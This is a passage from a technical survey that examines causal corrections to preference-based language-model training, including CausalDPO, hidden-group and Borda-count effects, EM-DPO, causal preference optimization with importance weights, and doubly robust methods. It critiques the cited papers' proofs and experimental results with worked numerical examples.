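The repairs to CDPO require a record of which context produced each label, but many datasets lack one. Some researchers infer the contexts by clustering the data and discourage the model from behaving differently across clusters. Others assume that annotators belong to a few unlabelled groups and train a separate model for each.

### CausalDPO and the claim that DPO amplifies confounding

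*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalDPO for language models that recommend products. The prompt describes a user's history. The preferred answer is an item the user later rated highly and the rejected answer is an item drawn at random, so nobody compares the two. The hidden confounder is the "environment", such as a season, a promotion or a fashion. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, for example, demand for medical supplies and fitness equipment rose together, and a model might wrongly learn that people who buy one want the other.

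Zhao and colleagues claim that DPO amplifies such associations. In their experiments, DPO training made a model recommend popular items more often and obscure ones less often. They also offer a proof in which they write the log-probability of an item as a weighted sum of an environment feature and everything else. If the feature accompanies preferred items more often than rejected ones, its weight grows in proportion to the number of training steps.

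The proof wrongly treats the gradient as constant. Suppose popularity is the only feature and the preferred item is the more popular one in 70% of pairs. DPO's loss is lowest when predictions match how often each label occurs, so the weight on popularity stops rising once the model predicts that popular items win 70% of the time. The same is true of any feature that predicts the labels, including a user's real tastes.

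DPO can still exaggerate the association in what the model generates, depending on $\beta$. In this example, training multiplies the odds of the popular item by $(0.7/0.3)^{1/\beta}$. That is about 4,800 at $\beta=0.1$ but only 1.5 at $\beta=2$, the value that worked best for Zhao and colleagues on one dataset. They also add to the bias by drawing rejected items at random from a large catalogue. Such items are usually obscure, so most pairs reward popularity whatever the environment. Drawing rejected items in proportion to their popularity would weaken this effect without any causal correction.

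### The algorithm

For each batch of training data, CausalDPO follows these steps:

1. Run each prompt through the language model and take its hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model.
2. Compress each hidden state into a shorter vector with a trainable linear layer.
3. Group the vectors with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense regions. It determines the number of clusters from the data and sets outliers aside.
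4. Convert the distance $D_{ik}$ between example $i$ and the centre of cluster $k$ into a soft membership, $p_{ik} = e^{-D_{ik}}/\sum_j e^{-D_{ij}}$. An example at distance 1 from one centre and 2 from another belongs 73% to the first and 27% to the second.
5. Average the memberships over the batch to estimate how common each cluster is.
6. Compute the DPO loss, add a penalty for differences between clusters, and update the model.

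The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CausalDPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \mathrm{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'})$$

where $P_m$ is the distribution of the model's outputs for preferred items in cluster $m$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. With $z,z'$ drawn from $P$ and $w,w'$ drawn from $Q$,

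$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[\kappa(z,z')] + \mathbb{E}[\kappa(w,w')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(z,w)]$$

The kernel $\kappa$ scores the similarity of two values. A Gaussian kernel gives 1 for identical values and approaches 0 for distant ones. Suppose all the outputs in one cluster equal one number and all those in another cluster equal a second number. If the similarity of the two numbers is 0.6, then MMD² is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD² is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

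Zhao and colleagues derive the backdoor formula, with clusters as the contexts and the estimates from step 5 as the weights. But those weights do not appear in the loss, and the DPO term does not depend on the cluster, so the algorithm never estimates preferences within each cluster or averages them. Only the penalty part of the correction affects training. It belongs to invariance learning, a family of methods that look for predictors that behave alike in every environment.

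For the lock-opening prompt, backdoor adjustment keeps the preferences of 0.9 and 0.2 and averages them, whereas an invariance penalty discourages the model from treating the contexts differently. CausalDPO's penalty also compares clusters that contain different prompts. Suppose users in one cluster buy bestsellers and users in another buy rare books. An accurate model would give higher probabilities to the bestseller purchases because they are easier to predict. The penalty pushes the model to close this gap even if nothing is confounded. If DBSCAN finds only one cluster in a batch, the penalty has nothing to compare, and the method reduces to plain DPO.

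### Can clusters reveal an unmeasured cause?

If CausalDPO did use its clusters for backdoor adjustment, the result for the lock-opening prompt would not change. All 100 appearances of the prompt have the same hidden state, whichever task they came from, so they all have the same cluster memberships. The share of labels favouring answer A is therefore 0.27 in every cluster and in any average across clusters. Backdoor adjustment needs to separate labels on the same comparison by context, and a cluster computed from the prompt cannot do this because it contains no information that the prompt lacks.

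The pseudocode clusters prompts alone, but the main text describes each sample as a prompt together with its preferred and rejected items. Clustering on all three could put opposite labels of the same comparison in different clusters, but only because those samples differ in which item won. The clusters would then be partly a consequence of the label, and adjusting for them would create bias.

As evidence that the clusters are meaningful, Zhao and colleagues plot them and find that they line up with item popularity in one dataset and with time in another. Both variables can be calculated from the data, so the plots do not show that clustering can find a cause that left no trace in the data. When a prompt reveals the environment, a model that reads the prompt can already take the environment into account. Zhao and colleagues also argue that the penalty helps even if the clusters do not match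 the true environments, because it smooths the model's outputs. That is a plausible argument for regularisation, but it does not depend on identifying a confounder.

### Results under four kinds of shift

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on data that differed from the training data in a known way. Hit rate at 10 is the share of test cases in which the correct item is among the model's top ten recommendations. NDCG also gives more credit when the correct item is ranked higher. The last column shows the relative gain over the best rival, averaged over hit rate and NDCG for the top 10 and top 20.

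| Shift | Test data | CausalDPO, hit rate at 10 | Best DPO-based rival | Best rival of any kind | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Yelp2018, with item popularity balanced | 1.53% | 1.02% | 1.02% | 22.3% |
| Temporal | MovieLens-10M, each user's latest ratings | 0.61% | 0.55% | 0.55% | 15.8% |
| Exposure | Book-Crossing, with missing ratings filled in by another model | 0.64% | 0.49% | 0.59% | 13.4% |
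| Mixed | Yelp2018, 80% popularity shift and 20% temporal shift | 0.53% | 0.51% | 0.51% | 44.9% |

The paper's headline gain of 17.17% is the average of the first three rows. The conference abstract of *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* gives 24.10%, the average of all four. The mixed-shift result in the fourth row accounts for the difference, and it is strange. CausalDPO's hit rate rises from 0.53% for the top ten to 1.51% for the top twenty, so positions 11 to 20 contain almost twice as many correct items as the first ten. Under the popularity shift alone, 85% of its top-twenty hits are in the first ten.

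All the scores are low. On Yelp2018, even the best model's ten suggestions miss the correct item more than 98% of the time. The task is hard, since the dataset lists 38,048 businesses and ten random guesses would succeed about 0.03% of the time. But low hit rates also make small differences hard to measure. On MovieLens, CausalDPO's lead is six hits per 10,000 test cases. If the two methods' hits were independent, it would take about 120,000 test cases to distinguish this lead from chance. The published tables have no error bars, and CausalDPO's MovieLens score differs between the main table (0.61%) and the ablation table (0.58%).

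The ablation suggests that the causal component contributed little to the large lead on Yelp2018. A model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training already had a hit rate of 1.47%, well above every competing method. CausalDPO added 0.06 percentage points to that, compared with 0.12 on Book-Crossing, where the rate rose from 0.52% to 0.64%.

In these tests, plain DPO scores 0.43% on MovieLens and 0.19% on Book-Crossing, below the 0.55% and 0.52% for supervised fine-tuning alone. This supports the claim that DPO can do harm when the data shift, and the penalty seems to prevent that harm. It remains unclear whether the clusters matter. CausalDPO also had the best scores on test data without a shift, where removing a useful association should have reduced accuracy. A placebo run with randomly assigned clusters would show whether any restraint on the model's outputs works as well.

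On Book-Crossing, an epoch (one pass over the training data) took 2,971 seconds with the correction, about 20% longer than the 2,482 seconds for DPO.

Zhao and colleagues did not test CausalDPO on chat data, and these results provide little evidence about chat models. In recommendation, the rejected item is drawn at random and success requires an exact match. In a chat dataset, both answers usually address the prompt competently, many different answers can be good, and the way the pairs are built does not create a popularity gap.

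### Hidden groups and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when the data don't record what kind of person is judging, ordinary reward models, like DPO, rank answers by Borda count, which is each answer's average probability of beating the alternatives.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them in the order B, C, A. Everyone chooses according to their ranking, and the dataset contains every pair equally often.

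| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B comes first, although 60% of annotators prefer A to both alternatives. The reason is visible in the loss. With $p_{ij}$ for the share of annotators who prefer answer $i$ to answer $j$, setting the derivative with respect to $r_i$ to zero gives

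$$\sum_{j\neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j\neq i} p_{ij}$$

The fitted rewards must reproduce each answer's total wins, and a higher reward means a higher total, but the rewards can still misstate how often one answer beats another. Here the fitted model gives B a 58% chance of beating A, while the true rate is 40%.

Annotators can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If the majority pretended to rank the answers A, C, B, the Borda counts would become 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive, which is well known in voting theory.

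Shirali and colleagues studied 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys, using reward values estimated for different political groups. They found that changing how often each option appeared as an alternative in the dataset could change the Borda ranking for 20% of the questions and the top option for 9%.

Confounding would add to these problems. If the mix of annotators varies between comparisons, the win rates in the Borda count are distorted.

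Siththaranjan and colleagues propose detecting hidden context with a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. On HH-RLHF, the estimated share of score variation due to hidden context in one version was 11% when trained on helpfulness labels alone, 23% on harmlessness labels alone, and 47% on both. Ranking answers by a score from the bottom of the distribution also made the reward model safer. With this ranking, a second version trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer higher on 13.4% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model, but was two points less accurate on helpfulness. The method detects disagreement without data on who disagrees, but it does not recover what each group wants.

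### What anonymous labels cannot reveal

If half of all labels favour each answer, every annotator may be indifferent and choosing at random, or two equal groups may hold firm and opposite views. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous choices between two answers cannot distinguish these cases, however many labels there are.

Asking the same people twice can help distinguish indifference from firm but opposing views. Indifferent annotators would contradict their earlier choice half the time, while annotators with firm views never would. Saravanan and colleagues show that the rate at which two different people disagree, minus the rate at which one person disagrees with themselves, measures lasting disagreement. This assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their views, so it fails if annotators remember and repeat their first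 choice.

Another solution is to offer annotators three answers at a time. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) uses a result from econometrics to show that this can identify the distribution of preferences in the population, even if each person makes only one choice. Suppose one group gives three answers rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and an equally large group gives them −2, 0 and 2. Every two-way comparison splits 50:50, as it would if all annotators were indifferent. In a three-way choice, the first and third answers each get about 44% of the votes and the second gets 12%, whereas indifferent annotators would give each a third. The proof assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that people's preferences are independent of which prompts and answers they see.

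### Mixtures of DPO models

EM-DPO, from Chidambaram and colleagues, looks for hidden groups with expectation–maximisation, a standard method for fitting models with unobserved categories. It starts with $K$ copies of the language model and alternates between two steps. The first estimates the probability that annotator $i$ belongs to group $k$:

$$\gamma_{ik} \;\propto\; \eta_k \prod_{j} P_k(\text{label } j \text{ of annotator } i)$$

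Here $\eta_k$ is the current estimate of the group's share of annotators, and $P_k$ is the probability that model $k$ gives to the annotator's choice. The second step trains each model with a DPO loss that weights annotator $i$'s labels by $\gamma_{ik}$, then sets $\eta_k$ to the average of those weights.

Several labels from one person make it much easier to infer which group that person belongs to. Suppose there are two equally common groups, and an annotator makes a choice that has probability 0.8 under the first group's model and 0.4 under the second's. The probability that the annotator belongs to the first group is 0.67 after one such choice and 0.89 after three.

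The method handles groups with different preferences, but it assumes that every group sees the same mix of prompts, so that the prompts are not confounded. The medical chatbot violates this assumption because doctors ask more of the technical questions.

*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne, Polak and colleagues, 2025) lets the group shares depend on the prompt. A small network predicts the shares $w_k(x)$ and is trained to match the estimated group memberships. If the groups are correct, replacing $w_k(x)$ with each group's overall share gives the backdoor adjustment. But a single label per person is not enough to identify the groups. For the lock-opening prompt, the observed preference of 0.27 could come from groups with preferences of 0.9 and 0.2 in a 10:90 mix, or from groups with preferences of 0.44 and 0.10 in an even mix. If both groups are equally common overall, the adjusted preference is 0.55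 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. Distinguishing these cases requires information beyond the labels on this prompt, and assumptions about how preferences relate across prompts could provide it.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on simulated annotators, each of whom had one of three personalities and made one choice. Two of the personalities were exact opposites. The table shows how accurately the best trained model for each personality predicted that personality's preferences.

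| Method | Personality 1 | Personality 2 (opposite of 1) | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate DPO models for the true groups | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Clusters of text embeddings, three-way choices | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| Clusters of text embeddings, two-way choices | 54.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% |
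| Plain DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

Three-way choices helped EM-DPO, as the theory predicts, but it still fell far short of the models given the true groups, which also had plenty of data. Clustering text embeddings is the closest available test of CausalDPO's way of finding contexts. With two-way choices, it did worse on average than plain DPO.

In a second test, simulated annotators from four countries each answered 32 survey questions. EM-DPO averaged 73.5% accuracy, compared with 73.0% for plain DPO and 74.0% for models given the annotators' countries. Country information improved accuracy by only one percentage point over plain DPO, so the test is weak evidence of how well EM-DPO finds the groups.

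Shirali and colleagues object that expectation–maximisation adds complexity and has no guarantee of finding the right groups. Their alternative needs only pairs of labels from the same person. DPO in effect replaces the average preference across people with the preference implied by the average reward. The correction adds the next term of the approximation:

$$\mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_u(\Delta_u)$$

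where $\Delta_u$ is the reward difference for a person of type $u$ and $\bar\Delta$ is its average. A second model, trained on the paired labels, estimates the variance. In a small simulation with three types of user, the corrected loss favoured the answers with the highest average reward, while plain DPO favoured a compromise between them. They did not test this correction on a language model.

### Instruments and the front door

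Causal inference has two standard tools for unmeasured confounders, instrumental variables and front-door adjustment. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of either with DPO.

An instrument is a variable that changes which comparisons people see, is unrelated to the confounder, and affects labels only through the comparisons. One candidate in PRISM is the set of models that replied to a participant's opening message. The participant's taste determines which of these models continues the conversation, but if the platform drew the set at random, the set would influence later comparisons without depending on taste. It would fail as an instrument if a poor opening reply affected how generously people rated later ones. Another difficulty is that answers differ in many features, such as length, tone and accuracy, and separating the effects of several features requires at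 least as many independent sources of variation.

Front-door adjustment needs a measured intermediate step that transmits the whole effect of the comparison on the label and that the confounder does not affect directly. What a reader notices in the two answers fails the second condition in the medical chatbot, because doctors and patients notice different things. Features computed from the text meet that condition, but they are always the same for a given pair of texts, and the method requires the intermediate step to vary while the comparison stays the same.

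## Can randomised ratings replace preference pairs?

Clustering and mixture models are attempts to correct confounded data after collection. Randomly assigning texts to readers prevents the confounding, because readers then don't influence which texts they judge. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) was an early paper to treat language-model tuning as a causal problem, and it introduced a training method based on this idea. The method, causal preference optimization (CPO, unrelated to contrastive preference optimization, which has the same initials), learns from single texts that readers have rated numerically and needs no comparisons.

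### The value of a model

Leave prompts aside for simplicity. Let $y$ be a text, $R$ a reader's rating of it, and $g(y)$ the average rating it would get if everyone read it. The value of a model $\pi$ is the average rating its texts would earn:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,g(y)$$

One could measure this by generating texts and asking people to rate them, but training changes the model at every step, and each new version would need new ratings. CPO instead reuses ratings of texts from some other distribution, $d(y)$. It assumes that readers receive texts at random and that positivity, also called overlap, holds, so that $d(y)$ is above zero for every text the model might write. Then

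$$V(\pi) = \sum_y d(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{d(y)}\,g(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim d}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{d(y)}\,R\right]$$

The first step multiplies and divides by $d(y)$, which is valid because of overlap. The second replaces $g(y)$ with the ratings in the data, which is valid because randomisation makes the people who read each text a fair sample of all readers. The ratio $w(y)=\pi(y)/d(y)$ is an importance weight, a factor that lets data from one distribution stand in for data from another. CPO trains the model to maximise the weighted average of the recorded ratings. These weights depend on how probable a text is, unlike the weights that corrected DPO in the lock-opening example, which depended on how common a context was.

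### Adding a model of the ratings

Doubly robust CPO (DR-CPO) adds an outcome model $\hat g(y)$, which predicts the rating of any text. With $\hat d$ for the text probabilities that the trainer uses, right or wrong, it maximises

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(y)\big] + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\hat d(y_i)}\big(R_i-\hat g(y_i)\big)$$

The first term is the outcome model's predicted rating for the language model's own texts. The second term corrects this prediction using the outcome model's errors on real ratings.

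Suppose the trainer fits $\hat g$ and $\hat d$ on separate data. Averaging the second term over the texts and ratings in the data gives $\sum_y d(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\hat d(y)}\,(g(y)-\hat g(y))$. Adding the first term and subtracting the true value leaves the bias:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V_{\text{DR}}\big]-V = \sum_y \pi(y)\left(1-\frac{d(y)}{\hat d(y)}\right)\big(\hat g(y)-g(y)\big)$$

Each term is a product of two errors. The first bracket is zero for every text if the text probabilities are right, and the second is zero if the outcome model is right. Either condition is enough to remove the bias, which is what "doubly robust" means. When both the probabilities and the outcome model are slightly wrong, the bias is a product of two small numbers, so it is often smaller than the bias from relying on either one alone.

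Suppose readers rate two texts from 1 to 5. Text A averages 2 and makes up 80% of the data, and text B averages 4 and makes up 20%. A new model writes A 30% of the time and B 70%, so its value is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.4. The plain average of the data is 2.4. Weighting the ratings by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for A and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for B raises the average to 3.4. The table also covers a trainer who wrongly believes that A and B were equally common, and an outcome model that wrongly predicts 3 for both.

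| Estimated value (the truth is 3.40) | Right text probabilities | Wrong text probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 3.40 | 2.08 |
| Wrong outcome model, no correction | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| DR-CPO, right outcome model | 3.40 | 3.40 |
| DR-CPO, wrong outcome model | 3.40 | 2.80 |

These are averages over many datasets. In a single dataset, CPO can be far off even with the right probabilities, because each rating of B has a weight of 3.5. If ratings of the same text have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the value estimated from 1,000 ratings is about 0.18 for CPO. For DR-CPO, it is 0.07 with the wrong outcome model and 0.05 with the right one, ignoring any error in averaging $\hat g$ over the model's texts.

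Readers' disagreement about a given text adds the same noise to both methods, so the comparison depends on the rest. With correct probabilities, DR-CPO has the lower variance exactly when

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[w\,(g-\hat g)\big] < \mathrm{Var}\big[w\,g\big]$$

A crude outcome model can meet this condition. Predicting 3 for everything helps here only because it centres the ratings, and CPO would gain as much if the trainer first subtracted 3 from every rating. Once ratings are centred, a bad outcome model can increase the variance. If it predicted +1 for A and −1 for B, the reverse of the truth, DR-CPO's variance would be about two and a half times CPO's.

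### How the objective differs from DPO's

The value $V$ contains no penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the model that maximises it always writes the highest-rated text. DPO balances reward against staying close to the reference model. If A and B are equally likely under the reference model, their rewards are 2 and 4, and $\beta$ is 1, DPO's optimum favours B by $e^2$, or about 7 to 1. A trainer can add the same penalty to CPO. Lin and colleagues discuss the connections between their objective, RLHF and DPO, but leave a formal derivation of those connections for future work.

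A different method for single ratings makes much of that link visible. A single rating has no second answer to cancel DPO's intractable term, $\beta\log Z(x)$. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, therefore train a second network, $b(x)$, to estimate it. With $s_\theta$ for the implicit reward, as before, their loss is

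$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R - b(x) - s_\theta(x,y)\big)^2\Big]$$

At the minimum of the loss, the implicit reward equals the average rating minus $\beta\log Z(x)$. DPO has the same solution if the Bradley–Terry rewards equal the average ratings. The loss has no importance weights, which Richemond and colleagues avoided because of their high variance. Its optimum does not depend on the distribution the answers came from, provided the data and the reference model cover the same answers. A judge model preferred their method to Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, another way of learning from single ratings, in 63.4% of comparisons with a 770-million-parameter model and 57.5% with a 3-billion-parameter one. Their main comparison did not include DPO. The method also does not remove confounding. If readers choose what they rate, it learns the average rating among those who chose.

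Pairs also have a statistical advantage. Some readers rate everything harshly. Random assignment turns that harshness into noise, but having the same reader compare two answers removes it. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar trade-off at Meta. They first trained a reward model to predict each advertisement's click rate from its text. It ranked similar texts less accurately than a model trained on pairs of advertisements that shared an image, title and targeting criteria and differed only in wording. The two advertisements in a pair may still have reached different people, since Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform best.

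Jiang and colleagues did randomise their final evaluation, assigning 34,849 advertisers to a writing tool based either on their model or on one that merely imitated good advertisements. Click rates were 6.7% higher with their model (p = 0.03). The trial supports the procedure as a whole, including its use of pairs from historical data, but it did not compare pairs with single ratings.

Randomisation and pairing are separate choices. A developer who can assign texts to readers at random can just as easily assign them pairs at random, and then use ordinary DPO.

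### Weights on long texts

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its importance weight is the product of their probability ratios. *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with out-of-date samples, points out that the variance of such a weight grows exponentially with length. Suppose each token's ratio averages 1 with a variance of 0.05, independently of the others. The average squared weight of a 100-token text is then $1.05^{100}$, or about 130, and 10,000 weighted ratings are about as informative as 76 unweighted ones. At 300 tokens, the average squared weight exceeds two million, and the estimate depends almost entirely on a handful of texts.

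Maximising the weighted average makes the problem worse. Long texts rarely repeat, so CPO's objective is in effect a sum of $\pi(y_i)R_i/d(y_i)$ over distinct texts. If all ratings are positive, an unconstrained model would maximise this sum by putting all its probability on the text with the largest $R_i/d(y_i)$. Ratings differ by a factor of five at most, while the probabilities of long texts differ by many orders of magnitude, so that text is likely to be the least probable one in the dataset, however readers rated it. The objective does nothing to prevent this, though a penalty or a short training run can limit it.

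Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty when it reuses text from an older version of a model, and researchers have tried several ways to control the weights. Some methods apply a separate, clipped weight to each token. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) attributes high-variance noise and irreversible training collapse to this practice. It instead uses one weight for the whole text, and keeps that weight manageable by taking the geometric mean of the token ratios. As *ReSPO* (2026) explains, the correction then depends on length. If the log-ratio averages 0.02 per token, the true weight is 2.7 for a 50-token text and about 22,000 for a 500-token text, yet both receive a weight of 1.02.

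Shen and colleagues replace the weight $W$ with $W^{c_1}e^{c_2(1-W)}$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. This equals 1 when $W=1$ and shrinks towards zero when $W$ is very large, so no single text can dominate, but the estimate is no longer unbiased. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the method raised average accuracy on mathematics problems to 70.0%, while the best competing method reached 59.1%. In that setting, the old texts come from an earlier version of the same model, and the trainer can compute their probabilities.

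Ratings of texts that people wrote lack this advantage, because randomising who reads what does not reveal $d(y)$. In a drug trial, the experimenter sets the probability of each treatment, so the weights are known. An experimenter who draws texts from a fixed list also knows their probabilities, but overlap fails because any text outside the list has a probability of zero, and a language model will nearly always write something new. The alternative is to treat the list as a sample from a wider distribution of writing and use another language model to estimate the probabilities. Lin and colleagues use estimated probabilities in practice. DR-CPO's guarantee then requires one of two estimates to be right, and the experiment's design does not ensure that either is.

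### Experiments with Llama 2

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on two datasets of rated texts, one about hate speech and one about Hong Kong. They compared CPO and DR-CPO with OO-RLHF, a form of RLHF for rated texts, and used GPT-4 as the judge. They did not include DPO as a baseline, so we cannot tell from these experiments whether randomised ratings are a good substitute for preference pairs.

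Lin and colleagues also report expected rewards, which are estimates of $V$. They had to stabilise the calculation against numerical underflow and overflow. A text of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, has a probability of $10^{-100}$, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Stabilising makes the calculation possible, but it cannot recover the information lost when a few enormous weights dominate the estimate.

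A further test was meant to show that DR-CPO withstands confounding, but it negated ratings so that high scores became low ones, which is closer to label corruption. Confounding changes which readers see which texts, while each recorded rating still reflects what the reader thought. Negating the ratings violates consistency, the assumption that the data record each reader's actual response, and reweighting readers or texts cannot correct the reversed scores.

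Double robustness corrects for negated ratings only if they stay out of the correction term. In the two-text example with centred ratings of −1 for A and +1 for B, the new model's value is 0.4, but an outcome model trained on negated ratings would estimate it as −0.4. If the correction term uses genuine ratings and the right text probabilities, DR-CPO recovers 0.4, with the extra variance described above. If the correction term also uses negated ratings, they match the outcome model's predictions, so the correction is zero and DR-CPO returns −0.4. Ordinary confounding is like this second case, because both terms normally use the same ratings. If a writer's texts are read mainly by fans, their generous ratings bias both the outcome model and the correction, and knowing the probability of each text does not help.

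A win rate in such a test is also hard to interpret, because a model that accurately learned reversed ratings should lose if the judge applies the original standard and win if it applies the reversed one.

### What logs can and cannot identify

Randomised ratings are expensive, while a popular chatbot constantly collects reactions from its users. Most of these reactions are implicit. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study signals such as whether a user copies an answer. Copying suggests approval, but not copying may mean nothing, since people often copy useful facts and rarely copy pleasant remarks. They model the chance of a copy as the probability that the user likes the answer times the probability that a satisfied user would copy it.

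Their method estimates both factors and is unbiased if the resulting guesses about each silent user are correct. This condition is hard to meet because the log contains only the product of the two factors. A copy rate of 30% could mean that 60% of users like the answer and half of them copy it, or that 30% like it and all of them copy it. Separating the factors requires assumptions about how each varies across answers. Wang and colleagues simulated the missing feedback from explicit ratings, so their experiments do not show how well such assumptions hold for real users.

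Explicit ratings in a log can be biased too, if users choose which model they talk to. Suppose half of all users like terse summaries and rate them 0.8 on average, while the other half rate them 0.3. A random sample of users would rate them 0.55 on average. But people who like terse summaries choose the model that writes them, and if they make up 90% of its users, the average rating in the log is 0.75. Comparing only ratings of the same summary does not remove the bias, because the people who saw that summary had still chosen the model that wrote it.

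In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) prove that a small experiment can solve this problem without the log. The experiment assigns models to users at random, so its ratings reflect how users in general judge a given output. A simulator reruns every candidate model on stored prompts, and scoring the simulated outputs by the experimental ratings gives each model's value. The simulator must reproduce what the models would have written for real users, and the experiment must cover the kinds of output the simulator produces. The proof also requires that users' hidden traits affect the output only through the recorded prompt and the choice of model. This is reasonable for a single reply from a model without memory, but it fails in longer conversations, where users influence later outputs.

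The log can still make the estimates more precise. Jin and Syrgkanis tested this with news summaries from 20 systems, simulating both the users' choices and the experiment. They measured regret, the average loss in quality from recommending a system other than the best one for each article.

| Ratings available | Regret, randomised ratings only | Regret, pooled with the log |
|---|---|---|
| 20 randomised, 2,000 logged | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
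| 200 randomised, 2,000 logged | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 20 randomised, 20,000 logged | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 200 randomised, 20,000 logged | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

The log helped when there were only 20 randomised ratings and made little difference when there were 200. The method in the middle column ignores the log, so its regret should not depend on the log's size. The 0.003 difference in its regret between the first and third rows therefore gives a sense of the noise. The gaps in the rows with 200 randomised ratings are much smaller than that.

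The same experiments tested a doubly robust correction for estimating how good each system is. When the outcome model was trained only on the biased log, the correction reduced the typical error from 0.048 to 0.031 with 800 randomised ratings, but only to 0.046 with 100. When the outcome model was trained on the randomised ratings themselves, the correction raised the error from 0.109 to 0.250 with 100 ratings, and from 0.060 to 0.080 with 800. This happened because 100 ratings spread over 20 systems leave about five for each, and the correction multiplies each of their errors by 20. In a simulation with strong self-selection, a deliberately oversimplified outcome model and 3,200 randomised ratings, the correction cut the error from 0.066 to 0.015.

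## Can doubly robust methods correct DPO on preference pairs?

DR-CPO needs a numerical rating for each text, but DPO's data consist of choices between two answers. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) adapts double robustness to such choices in a method called doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO). Debiased DPO (DB-DPO), a method from 2026, makes a similar correction when an AI judge has supplied most of the labels. Both methods can compensate for errors in the auxiliary models that training relies on, but neither can repair human labels distorted by an unrecorded factor.

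### What DRPO estimates

DRPO trains a model to win comparisons against the kind of answers found in the dataset. For a given prompt, let $d(y)$ be the distribution that the recorded answers came from, and let $g(y,y')$ be the probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$. The target is the model's total preference,

$$p(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim d}\big[g(y,y')\big]$$

averaged over prompts. A model that writes exactly like the dataset scores 0.5.

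Like DR-CPO, DRPO combines two ways of estimating this. A preference model $\hat g$ compares answers generated from $\pi$ with the recorded ones, and the weights $w(y)=\pi(y)/\hat d(y)$ adjust the recorded labels, where $\hat d$ is the trainer's model of how the recorded answers arose. A pair $y_1,y_2$ with label $L$ contributes

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(y,y_1)+\hat g(y,y_2)\big]\;+\;\tfrac12\big[w(y_1)-w(y_2)\big]\big[L-\hat g(y_1,y_2)\big]$$

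As in DR-CPO, the second part corrects the first. It contains both weights because a vote for $y_1$ is also a vote against $y_2$.

Suppose $\hat g(y,y')$ and $\hat g(y',y)$ always sum to 1, as probabilities for the two orders should. Averaging over the data then gives a bias of

$$\sum_{y,y'}\pi(y)\,d(y')\left(1-\frac{d(y)}{\hat d(y)}\right)\big(\hat g(y,y')-g(y,y')\big)$$

which is zero if either $\hat d$ or $\hat g$ is right.

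For example, suppose 80% of recorded answers are A and 20% are B, people prefer B to A 80% of the time, and a new model writes B 70% of the time. Its total preference is 0.65, counting identical answers as ties. A preference model that predicts 0.5 for every pair would estimate 0.50. If the trainer wrongly believes that A and B were equally common, weighting alone would give 0.42, making the new model look worse than the old one. DRPO's estimator gives 0.65 if either the preference model or the assumed frequencies are wrong, and 0.54 if both are.

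### What the theorem guarantees

DRPO maximises this estimate minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $\hat d$, which also serves as the reference model. Xu and colleagues measure the result by the gap between the trained model's total preference and the best that its model class can achieve. They prove that the gap is at most of the order of

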